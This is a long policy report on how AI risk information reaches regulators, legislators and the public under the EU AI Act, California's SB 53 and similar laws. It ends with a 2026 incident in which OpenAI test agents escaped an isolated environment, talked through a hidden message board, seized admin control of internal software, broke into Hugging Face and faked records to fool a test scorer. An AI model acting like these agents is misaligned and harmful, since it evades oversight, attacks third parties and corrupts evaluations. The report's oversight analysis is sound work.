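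The public is entitled to less. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary", which means, according to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, when publication is needed to reduce risks. A company can skip the summary if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer", meaning roughly that it is no riskier than a suitable earlier model. The company makes this judgement first, using evidence the public can't see, and only the AI Office can correct it.

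In practice, California's rule partly fills this gap. A large developer that releases a model in both California and the EU has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments under the California rule, and anyone in Europe can read it online. The EU's AI Office still receives far more than California's OES does.

Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to protect intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections and investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Officials may ask only for information they strictly need and must keep it secure. Under the EU AI Office's code, a national authority that wants a company's technical documentation must request it through the AI Office and show that its supervisory work strictly requires it. A small EU member such as Malta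 or Estonia can therefore get the evidence in limited cases, but small states outside the EU have no equivalent right.

Outsiders can also try requesting documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents it holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission can refuse if release would undermine public security, commercial interests or an investigation. It must still release a document that falls under the commercial or investigation exception if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only some passages are sensitive, it must release the rest, whichever exception applies.

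The outcome of a request for a Model Report is hard to predict. In several kinds of case, including mergers and state aid, EU courts have let the Commission presume that a whole file is confidential. In 2020, however, the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a company's clinical study report, because the company had not shown concretely how release would harm it. A requester would rely on the medicines case, while a developer would cite Article 78 and the cases that allow a presumption of confidentiality. A successful request would most likely produce a heavily redacted report. Asking which Model Reports the AI Office has received, and when, may be more useful, since a list of model names and dates reveals very little about how to misuse a model.

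### New York, Illinois and a revoked federal order

New York and Illinois have passed laws that share the main elements of California's, which are transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul said at the signing that large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one happened, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and report every year. If a model causes harm in all three states, officials in each may receive reports about it before the public does.

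President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He could end the reporting duty on his own because the order relied on a general statute, the Defense Production Act, and no statute specifically required the reports. The order did not require companies to publish what they reported, so outsiders were left with little record of what officials had learned.

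| Duty | Reader | Timing | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Redactions allowed, with reasons |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | By the day of release | Redactions allowed, with reasons |
| SB 53 internal-use risk summary | OES | Every three months, or another schedule the company chooses | Exempt from public records requests; need-to-know access |
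| SB 53 incident report | OES, which may pass it to the Legislature and others | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at risk | Exempt from public records requests |
| SB 53 annual incident report | Legislature and Governor | From January 1, 2027 | Anonymised and aggregated |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | Article 78 |
| EU summary of the Model Report | Public | When needed to reduce risks | Not required for "similarly safe or safer" models |
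| Executive Order 14110 reports | US federal government | Revoked January 2025 | No duty to publish |

### Confidential reporting as a model

Companies disclose most of the detailed information in the table through confidential reporting, in which a public authority receives the information but keeps it from the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design for such a system. Three of its ten authors worked on it while at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report. Another author, Gillian Hadfield, later advised on California's November 2026 recommendations.

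Under their design, only governments see how a company trains a model and where it plans to use it. Governments, other developers and selected experts from universities and civil society all see the results of safety tests, the protections in place, and incidents, including near misses. A developer gets this information only if it contributes its own, which gives companies a reason to join. The experts also advise officials on what to ask for, and they must be able to keep confidential information secure.

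The division is hard to draw in practice. In the design's biology example, only governments receive evaluations of a model's general skill in biology, while all three groups receive the results of tests for dangerous biological abilities. One experiment can easily measure both. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but do not propose a precise line.

SB 53 adopted only part of this design. It sends reports to government but gives outside experts and rival developers no access to them. The only American recipients the design itself names are agencies and White House offices, so members of Congress would depend on what those bodies told them.

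Kolt and colleagues say that an authority needs secure storage, staff who understand the material, the resources and legal authority to act, and enough independence to act impartially before it can do much with a confidential report. They suggest sending results on different subjects to different bodies, so that a biosecurity agency, for example, receives the biology results. Of these needs, SB 53 deals mainly with storage. If OES finds a summary vague, it can ask for the full assessment, but the act does not oblige the company to provide it. The European Commission is better placed because it has been able to demand information and access to models since August 2026. Britain's AISI has no statutory powers, so it relies on companies' cooperation.

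Staffing may be the hardest part, since relatively few people can read a dangerous-capability evaluation critically and AI companies want to hire them. As a small example, *Trust but Verify* credits one writer who has since joined OES, another who has joined Anthropic, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring expertise into government, but they raise the risk of regulatory capture.

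Companies may also fear that confidential reporting will expose their secrets to competitors, that admitting a failure will hurt their reputation or bring lawsuits, or that rivals will stay out and avoid the same costs. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from reports that go to other developers, and protecting companies from liability that arises from what they report. In a voluntary system, companies could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. Penalties for false reports, and auditors to detect them, would guard against the most obvious abuse.

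Although these measures help the authority trust the company, they give outsiders no more reason to trust the authority. Suppose a developer tells OES that a model it uses internally has begun evading its monitoring, and six months pass without any announcement. OES may have pressed the company to fix the fault, judged the danger to be small, or never read the report. Legislators and campaign groups could not tell which, so they could not credit the agency for doing its job well or blame it for doing nothing.

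Confidentiality has advantages, but an agency can show that it acted without publishing what companies told it. It could report how many summaries it received, how often it asked for more information, how long companies took to answer, and how many companies changed something as a result. SB 53 does not require any of this. The annual incident report it requires can also leave out what officials did about the incidents.

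### Employees who take the information out

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, but without legal protection, the company can use contracts and the threat of dismissal to keep them quiet. SB 53 bars frontier developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

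The earlier version of the California law in the CalMatters record protected any employee, and the word "covered" was added later. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A member of a safety testing team probably qualifies, but an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming log may not. An outside contractor hired to test the model by attacking it may not qualify either.

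An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other employees who report a violation of law. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, the older law covers an ordinary engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised test. But if the company never promised the test, the engineer may know of a serious danger and have no violation to report.

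Those who do qualify have fairly strong rights in court. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

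SB 53 protects covered employees only if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect them if they go to a newspaper or a foreign regulator. California's older law does protect testimony to public bodies that are holding a hearing, so legislators can hear from employees about suspected violations. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, so what whistleblowers disclose under SB 53 usually reaches the government but not the public. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

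Whistleblowers cannot replace regular reporting. They come forward at unpredictable times, often know only part of what happened, and may misread what they saw. They are most useful for showing that a company's official account is incomplete. The narrow definition in SB 53 is therefore a more serious weakness, because the law has no audits.

### From the text to practice

Reading a law shows what a company must send and who may read it, but not whether the company sends it, whether the contents are any good, or whether anyone uses them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices in carrying out SB 53 will shape how the state manages risk for years. These choices include which companies the act should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. All of them affect who learns what, even if the Legislature never amends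 the act.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets the definitions. They often can't, because a developer might not disclose how much computing power it used.

*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed, so the state should first collect evidence and then use it to write better policy. One of the paper's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and now works at Anthropic. Despite these ties, the paper also concludes that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents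 reaches the government.

Getting evidence to the government achieves only part of that plan if legislators never see it. The first annual reports from OES and the Attorney General will be an early test of whether they do. If the reports contain little more than a count of incidents, legislators will be revising SB 53 in 2027 with much the same information as the public.

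## What companies publish and what readers must pay for

California's law requires large developers to publish certain documents but lets them decide much of the content. Several research groups have scored what companies published, so there is fairly good evidence on which kinds of information are usually missing. Some of the missing information later appears in subscription newspapers. Readers also have to buy other material they need, including the technical standards that companies say they follow.

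### Three sets of scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the French non-profit SaferAI, scores the promises of twelve companies that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and then did so. Six others agreed but had published nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores disclosure, based on whether each company had made particular facts about its main model public, from the size of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more broadly, with information sharing as one of six subjects. The institute has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development, but outside reviewers set the grades.

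| Study | Date | Sample | Criteria | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | December 2025, later revised | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic); median 18% |
| Wan and colleagues | December 2025 | 13 companies, one model each | 100 indicators, one point each | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM); mean 41 |
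| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 9 companies | 37 indicators, graded by seven reviewers | F to C+ |

The rankings differ because the studies measure different things. Anthropic came first in two of them but placed in the middle group of the Transparency Index. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

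### What the frameworks leave out

SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which have had decades to develop their safety practices, so low scores were to be expected. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That score is a better guide to what is feasible now. Companies can't easily argue that a commitment is impossible to publish when a competitor has already published it.

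One of the most common gaps is in looking for unknown kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

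No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A company can therefore commit to outside review in its framework and still decide what others learn about that review.

The frameworks also set out who should get test results. Anthropic scored highest on this, at 77%, because it named several audiences, including the public, government bodies, its own staff and its board. OpenAI scored 75% for its commitment to publish risk information but only 10% for sharing it with governments and other companies, because it did not specify what it would share. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the UAE government. G42 came third overall, and SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.

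### What the Transparency Index finds missing

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. They suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a product, while evidence of risk can increase a company's legal liability.

Even published results were hard to check. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and only three companies reported how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), adds that developers rarely publish results for frontier models on benchmarks for responsible AI, a field that includes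 fairness and privacy as well as safety.

Companies disclosed the least about how they build their models. On average, they earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data and 26% for computing power. Copyright lawsuits give them a reason to say little about data. A legislator worried about biological weapons probably doesn't need to know the mix of languages in a training set, but computing power matters more because it determines which models SB 53 covers.

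IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but readers learn less from it about frontier risk. IBM estimated that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and being open about a fairly weak model gives away fewer secrets and reveals fewer dangers. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

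Public information can also be hard to find. For six companies that did not submit their own reports, the researchers searched public sources and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found material that the agent had missed on eight. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and the resulting corrections and new disclosures raised the average by almost 10 points. About a quarter of the final average therefore came from this stage, which would not have been available to a member of the public reading the same websites.

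### Whether disclosure is rising or falling

The Transparency Index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* leads with the fall, but also notes that the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. Much of the 17-point drop may come from these stricter criteria. The AI Index also reports a decline in transparency in 2025, but this appears to be the same finding rather than separate confirmation.

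The number of companies submitting reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. Mistral did not submit one, which probably explains part of its 37-point drop. Meta and OpenAI both submitted reports, so a missing report can't explain why Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14.

Some of the decline is clearly real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies also described the stages of training. But eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised such protection found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

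The number of documents about risk is growing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But a new version can promise less than the old one. SaferAI compared successive versions from two companies:

- In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "may notify".
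- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

SaferAI could not tell whether the two companies had learned something or lowered their standards, because neither explained its changes. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published a long explanation that critics could answer. In July, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported a wider retreat, based on the Future of Life Institute's index.

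Companies also publish material that counts for little in the indices. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) uses this report to argue that companies should first decide who a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it. A legislator may well learn more from the Mali case than from a benchmark score, but the Transparency Index gives a company one point for disclosing misuse incidents, the same as for naming its cloud provider.

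Companies publish more documents about risk than they did two years ago, but some of these documents commit them to less, and they probably disclose less about training. The Transparency Index covered models from the first half of 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has changed anything.

### What the scorers cannot see

All three studies depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose. A system card that describes twenty tests gets the same score whether the company ran only those twenty or ran twenty-five and left out the five with the worst results. Scorers notice an omission only if one of their questions covers it, and the most important omission may concern a danger that nobody has listed.

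SaferAI could not check whether companies kept their promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Grok 4 also exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in an earlier draft of the framework. The final version, published in August, contained no such thresholds. Outsiders could spot the change only because xAI had published the draft. SaferAI could also give a poor score to a careful company that writes little down.

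Surveys fill some of the gaps. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies covered by the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index answered its survey. In 2026, five of nine answered, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that three of those four received an overall F. Those three may be less safe, or they may just have given the reviewers less to credit. The survey answers were the companies' own accounts.

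*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, describes four kinds of practice that a company could use to keep evidence of danger from having any effect. The scored documents contain a possible example of each.

**Information generation** means influencing what research gets done. If a company never looks for unknown kinds of risk, it will have no findings about them to disclose. **Information visibility** means controlling who sees the results, as in the release of Grok 4 without a model card. **Perceived credibility** is how far people trust the evidence. High test scores look more convincing when the company doesn't mention that the model may have trained on the questions. **Information acknowledgment** is whether a company recognises a risk at all. Cohere's framework excludes the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously,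 on the grounds that research into it is immature. That could be a reasonable scientific judgement or a convenient way to avoid the subject, and readers can't tell which from the framework alone.

Ezell and Bucknall based these categories on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The comparison shows what companies with dangerous products can do, but not how often AI companies do it. Lawsuits eventually made millions of internal tobacco documents public, but researchers have nothing similar for AI.

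The study groups possible remedies into seven types. In AI, they might work like this:

- **Improving scientific oversight:** independent scientists review how a company designs its tests.
- **Altering liability and immunity rules:** courts treat a company more harshly if it hid a danger than if it reported one.
- **Externalising risk assessments:** someone other than the developer does the testing.
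- **Limiting confidentiality protections:** a company can't claim that a safety result is a trade secret.
- **Protecting people who report risks:** whistleblowers keep their jobs.
- **Expanding legal privileges:** opponents can't use a company's honest internal review against it in court.
- **Mandating experimentation:** the law requires certain tests.

Some of these measures conflict. Limits on confidentiality open existing records, while wider privileges keep some records closed so that staff will be more willing to write them. Publication rules mostly affect what outsiders can see and do little about tests that a company never ran.

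### News and analysis for subscribers

Journalists sometimes report what companies leave out, and the first report is often behind a paywall, as it was with GPT-6.1 Astra. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Transparency Index, which scored the same model, gave OpenAI and three other companies credit for testing risks and publishing the results at release. None of its 100 indicators covers how long the tests lasted. Readers of the free index and readers of the paid newspaper could easily have formed different views of o3.

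The main facts in a paywalled article soon appear in free coverage, because copyright protects the article's wording and not the facts in it. But free versions often leave out who the sources were, how many there were, and what the company said in reply. Without those details, it is harder for a parliamentary researcher to judge whether a story is solid enough to raise at a hearing. Paid reports aren't necessarily more reliable, though, since anonymous sources have their own motives.

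Analyst firms such as Gartner sell assessments of AI suppliers, mainly to large businesses. AI companies also give business customers security audit reports under confidentiality agreements. A bank that buys an AI system may therefore know more about the supplier's security than the legislators who make the rules for banks. The Future of Life Institute's index is a partial substitute, and eWeek recommends it for comparing suppliers' governance. But it grades whole companies, so a buyer cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is safe to use.

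Academic journals are a smaller obstacle, because AI researchers post most of their technical papers online for free. Paywalls are more common in biology and law, and readers may need papers from those fields to judge, for example, whether a laboratory step that a model explained is difficult. An article typically costs $30 to $40, although authors often send a copy to anyone who asks.

### Standards for sale

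A technical standard is a set of requirements agreed by a committee and usually sold by the body that publishes it. The best-known one for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that auditors had certified it under this standard. The announcement was free to read, but anyone who wants to know exactly what the auditors checked has to buy the standard, for around 200 Swiss francs. The standard contains no test results for any model, so a certificate mostly shows that a company has certain procedures.

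Standards have more legal weight in the EU. The European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" to go with a law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. People might therefore have to pay for the standard to find out what compliance means in practice.

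Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on detecting nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On March 5, 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards are part of EU law due to their legal effects, and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others.

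The ruling lets people request harmonised standards from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the access law someone might also use to request a Model Report. It does not make all standards free. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards, so a charity that obtains one can't assume it may put the text on its website. Officials in smaller states outside the EU can ask too, but the Commission doesn't have to give them the texts.

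For AI, the ruling will matter most once harmonised standards support the AI Act. Under Article 40, high-risk systems and general-purpose models that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the act's requirements that the standards cover. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for high-risk systems, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. Until a standard for frontier models exists, their developers can use the Code of Practice, which is free online. If a harmonised standard later replaces the code, the ruling should prevent the rules for frontier models from moving behind a paywall.

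The ruling applies only to finished standards with a reference in the Official Journal. Committees draft these standards mostly out of public view, apart from a public consultation, and large companies can more easily afford to send people to the meetings. By the time a campaign group can request the text, the committee has settled what counts as adequate testing. European bodies also often adopt texts from ISO and IEC, which sell them worldwide. In late 2024 ISO and IEC went to the General Court to challenge the Commission's release of standards based on their work.

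### What a small office can afford

In Britain, about four in five voluntary organisations have an annual income below £100,000. A member of the European Parliament gets just under €60,000 a year to run an office, with staff paid separately. The table compares these two budgets with approximate list prices for one reader, at $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Purchase | Approximate price | Share of a £100,000 charity's income | Share of a €60,000 office allowance |
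|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, one copy | $250 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Wall Street Journal, one year | $500 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Wall Street Journal, Financial Times and The Information, one year | $1,500 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Bloomberg financial data terminal, one year | $30,000 | 23% | 43% |

A small organisation can afford a newspaper or a standard if it has a particular reason to buy one, but professional data and analyst services are too expensive for most. Licences add to the cost because they usually cover one reader and forbid sharing, so a coalition of ten charities that all need to read ISO/IEC 42001 may have to pay about $2,500. Prices for the same European standard vary between countries, and some buyers go to Estonia's national standards body because it charges much less than larger ones.

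Legislators in wealthy countries have less of a problem because parliamentary libraries often subscribe for them. For charities and smaller parliaments, the larger expense is usually the staff time needed to read what is already free. SaferAI's researchers reviewed just over 100 pages of safety frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores. The Transparency Index took its team a year. At a salary of $60,000 a year, one month of a researcher's time costs $5,000, more than three times the combined price of the three news subscriptions.

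## Who learned what in the AI incidents of 2026

Companies write system cards and safety frameworks at their own pace, but they have less control over timing when something goes wrong. Incidents are therefore a good way to see who gets risk information first and how much they get. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

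The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the hacking. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code.

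### Warnings inside OpenAI

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report describing warnings its staff had before the breach. In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that was supposed to supply them with software packages. The notes grew into a message board. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

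On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on July 6, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents had internet access again the next day.

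Several people at OpenAI therefore knew parts of the story weeks before the breach. But in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Economic models of disclosure usually treat a company as a single party that is aware of everything its employees know. Here the information asymmetry began inside the company, and no disclosure rule could have made OpenAI's leaders report something they did not yet understand.

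### How the news got out

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had already informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

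On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own infrastructure. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

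OpenAI told the public just a day later, but its first account left out a lot. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but did not mention the message board or the compromise that staff had found on July 5. On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) noted that this update ran to seven bullet points, while Hugging Face's report, published alongside it, ran to 23 pages. The public learned of the earlier compromise in early August, when OpenAI gave a talk at a security conference, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

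The table shows when each group learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible, or got access to OpenAI's records, counting from the end of the breach on July 13.

| Reader | Date | Days after the breach | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's responders | July 20 | 7 | Their own logs and Hugging Face's evidence |
| Hugging Face | July 20 | 7 | OpenAI's preliminary findings |
| European Commission | July 20 or 21, going by officials' account | 7 or 8 | A private briefing |
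| The public | July 21 | 8 | A statement that left out the earlier warnings |
| METR and Redwood Research | Working with OpenAI by July 29 | 16 or fewer | Internal transcripts, under an agreement with OpenAI |
| California officials | Probably July 21 | 8 | Apparently only what was public |

### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, so SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) would have fallen on August 4. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of OES testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to a September report by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law is not meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies.

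Neither remark identifies the part of the definition that the breach failed to meet. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through it in July. Since nobody was hurt, only the clause on models that deceive their developer could apply, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions:

- The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
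- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. They thought the breach arguably met this condition, since ExploitGym tests hacking in a controlled setting and nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company.
- The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was a long way from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

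Evidence that came out on August 26 strengthens the case for reporting. Outside investigators found that agents had tried to fake the records of their actions and sometimes succeeded. But the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, so lawyers could still dispute whether they had deceived OpenAI. OpenAI described the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and warned that others would copy the method deliberately. This makes it harder to argue that the incident showed no increase in catastrophic risk.

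These facts appeared 16 days after Snow testified. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law is wrong to make the duty to report depend on someone already having this kind of information, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

A mandatory report might not have told the state much anyway. According to Arnold and Llerena, the incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois require little more than a date and a brief summary, and the public knew more than that by August 4. OES would have gained more from a report on the compromise of Artifactory, which was still secret in July, but that compromise hadn't injured anyone either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

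Legislators were no better informed than OES. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation, which may produce more information.

### What the notice to the EU led to

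On July 31, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The day before, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Commission can't have learned of OpenAI's role in its incident long before the public did, since OpenAI discovered that role on July 20 and announced it on July 21.

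The notices led to talks and a promise of more information, but officials had not decided whether to take formal steps. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The companies received the requests in October, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, although the AI Office had held enforcement powers since August 2. The Commission was also asking frontier developers in general about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

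On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

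The AI Office's legal basis for acting is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the AI Office will have less power over unreleased models than over released ones, even though outsiders already know less about them.

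Another incident shows how little the public can learn from a government-only report. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of this in early September, when Reuters reported it based on outside research and two sources. On September 7, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI's filing but would not disclose its date, so nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can check it. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, so the date largely determines whether OpenAI complied, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

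### What METR could examine

Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. They published their findings on August 26, about six weeks after the breach, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

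About 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Redwood Research. The investigators also revised OpenAI's first explanation, finding that the agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked and less to steal the answers. The difference matters to anyone who relies on test results, because a model that learns to fool a scoring program could make many of its scores misleading. Around 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some faked records, all on a small scale.

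Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

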